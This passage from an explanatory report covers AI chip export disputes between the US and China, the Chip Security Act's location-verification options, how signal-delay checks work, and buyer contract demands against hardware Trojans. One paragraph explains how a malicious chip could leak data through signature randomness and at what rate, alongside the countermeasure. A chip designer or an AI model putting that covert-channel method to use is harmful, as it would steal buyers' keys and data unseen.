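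Chinese pressure on Nvidia grew after the summons. In August 2025, news agencies reported that officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause work on it. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. The regulator does not appear to have published any technical findings about the H20.

The dispute then moved to the H200, a more powerful chip that President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell to China in December 2025. In January 2026, Chinese authorities restricted purchases to "necessary" cases such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Observers disagreed about whether the aim was to help Chinese chip makers, reduce a security risk or gain leverage in trade talks. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got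 approved to buy Nvidia chips* cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s. But The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that by November Nvidia was selling only small numbers, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s.

An effort to reduce dependence explains these decisions better than a belief that the chips contain a kill switch. A government that had found one would probably not have left import volumes open to negotiation. Security could still be a sincere concern, because a country that relies on a rival's chips has reason to worry about functions it can't inspect. Like section 5949, the Chinese limits restrict chips based on who supplies them rather than on an inspection of the hardware, although both governments mention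 backdoors.

### The Chip Security Act

The American proposals that the Chinese regulator cited were mainly about smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other members of the House introduced a matching bill. Smugglers typically use a shell company to import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months. The US agency that enforces export controls has few staff and can't follow every shipment. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

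Supporters also argue that checks would help honest buyers, because the US government could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries if exporters could show where their chips were. The original bill, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), already included this argument.

The bill has become less strict since then. The wording that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a lighter version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, which didn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown. In the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June, exporters could satisfy the requirement in several ways:

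- inspectors regularly visit the customer's site and count the chips;
- a US company that controls and operates the chips, or another body the government considers reliable, attests that none are missing;
- software or firmware checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted server;
- the exporter uses another method that the Secretary of Commerce accepts.

This version applies only to exported AI chips for data centres, so it excludes chips in phones, cameras and cars, the focus of most research on accelerator Trojans. It exempts foundries that only manufacture the chip and requires the designer to prove the chip's location, but not that its circuit is free of Trojans.

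The act was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final bill with few changes, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill. The Commerce Department would then have a year under the June wording to write the final rules, so the checks would probably not become compulsory before late 2027.

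### How signals reveal a chip's location

A location check by signal delay relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number with a secret key that only it should have and sends it back. If the reply takes a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

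$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

In optical fibre, signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so can't make a distant chip look close. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because the network may be busy.

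The method fails if someone copies the secret key out of the chip, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. It also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The US government issued a separate rule about such remote access in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

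### Can a location check be abused?

Opponents argue that any remote function gives attackers a new way in. A location check needs software that answers messages from outside, and such software can have flaws. Whoever runs the servers also learns from the replies where the world's AI chips are. A kill switch would be far more dangerous because it would shut chips down on command, so a hacker who gained control of it could disable a hospital's or a bank's systems.

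A required check could also help a dishonest designer. It would give them an innocent explanation for circuitry that communicates externally, and the check's signed replies could carry stolen data. Many signature schemes use a random number for each signature, and a malicious chip could set this number to encode a message. A chip that signed one reply per hour and hid 32 bits in each could leak 768 bits per day, so a 1,000-token prompt of 17,000 bits would take about 22 days. This is too slow for mass surveillance but fast enough to steal an encryption key. A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message would close this channel.

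The H20 dispute supports the argument by opponents of a tracking requirement that it would damage trust. The Chinese regulator cited what was only a proposal for tracking as grounds for suspicion, and a legal requirement would give other governments a stronger reason to buy elsewhere. Supporters argue that smuggling also harms trust, and that a check with published rules is easier to accept than a secret one. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers.

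Huizenga's June text addresses the objection by stating that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area), physical changes to the chip for location checks, or anything that seriously weakens the chip's security. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, which supports the act, also stresses that the checks must not affect how chips function. The clause is weaker than a ban, and a company could still add such functions voluntarily. The text also calls for a study of whether stronger mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities, but the study would be due only after two years, when the basic checks would already be in use.

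Nvidia can check the location of its chips with Fleet Intelligence, an open-source program that customers install on their servers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program can read operating data but can't change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the program estimates location from this data and from signal delay. On the two newest generations of chips, the program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

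On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but hasn't said what happens to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's own tool makes it harder to argue that tracking can't work, although nobody has published results on how well the tool resists determined smugglers.

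Open-source software only partly answers the objection. A customer can read the program and see what it sends, but the program gets its information from closed firmware and a closed chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes a separate processor that would monitor the accelerator from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor's design would be open for rival governments to inspect, which would make it easier to trust, but a buyer would still have to trust the accelerator.

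### What a buyer can ask for

Companies can write their own requirements into purchase contracts without waiting for laws. The table lists the most common requirements and how much each would help against a Trojan that the designer planted.

| Demand | What the buyer gets | Can it reveal a designer's Trojan? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of origin | The maker and country | No |
| Hardware bill of materials | A list of parts and their suppliers | No |
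| Access to source code | The circuit description | Yes, if someone reads it and the chip matches it |
| Independent review | An outside expert's reading of the design | Yes, on the same condition |
| Open design | Source code that anyone can read | Yes, on the same condition |
| A second supplier as a reserve | Continued deliveries | No |
| A second supplier's chip running the same inputs | Answers to compare | Yes for wrong answers, no for copied data |

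A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a standard format for one in 2023. The list helps buyers comply with bans such as section 5949 and identify affected products if someone finds a Trojan in a core. But many lists don't include anything inside the packaged chip or every firm that worked on it. For Jalapeño, such a list might name OpenAI and TSMC but leave out Broadcom, which did the silicon implementation. A buyer worried about designers should therefore ask for every licensed core and every firm that worked on the netlist.

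From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require device makers to exercise due diligence when they use components from other firms. The act also requires a list of software components, but not of hardware. Due diligence could in principle include a review of an accelerator's design, though a company may well settle for the vendor's assurances.

Britain's dealings with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei show how much work a source code review takes. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in England where staff with British security clearance examined its products, and a board that included intelligence officials later supervised the work. In 2018, the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre couldn't reliably show that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. The same problem would arise with a chip, because a vendor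 could show inspectors a clean design and manufacture another.

Open designs let a buyer choose the reviewer and publish the results. For example, Hasan and colleagues were able to find the missing access check in NVDLA because its source code is public. But a manufacturer can change an open design before using it, and a public design may go for years without anyone reading it closely. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions that processors understand, and a company can follow it while keeping its chip design completely closed. The EU funds RISC-V processors and AI accelerators mainly to depend less on foreign technology, so public money for RISC-V doesn't by itself give buyers a design they can inspect.

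Buying from several suppliers helps in different ways depending on how the buyer uses the chips. A car maker that puts one firm's accelerator in half its cars and another firm's in the rest limits the damage from a Trojan but does not find out whether there is one. To check, it could replay a sample of recorded camera images from each half on the other firm's chip and compare the outputs. This would cost far less than putting two chips in every car, and it could reveal an attack after the fact if the cars had kept the images and their original outputs.
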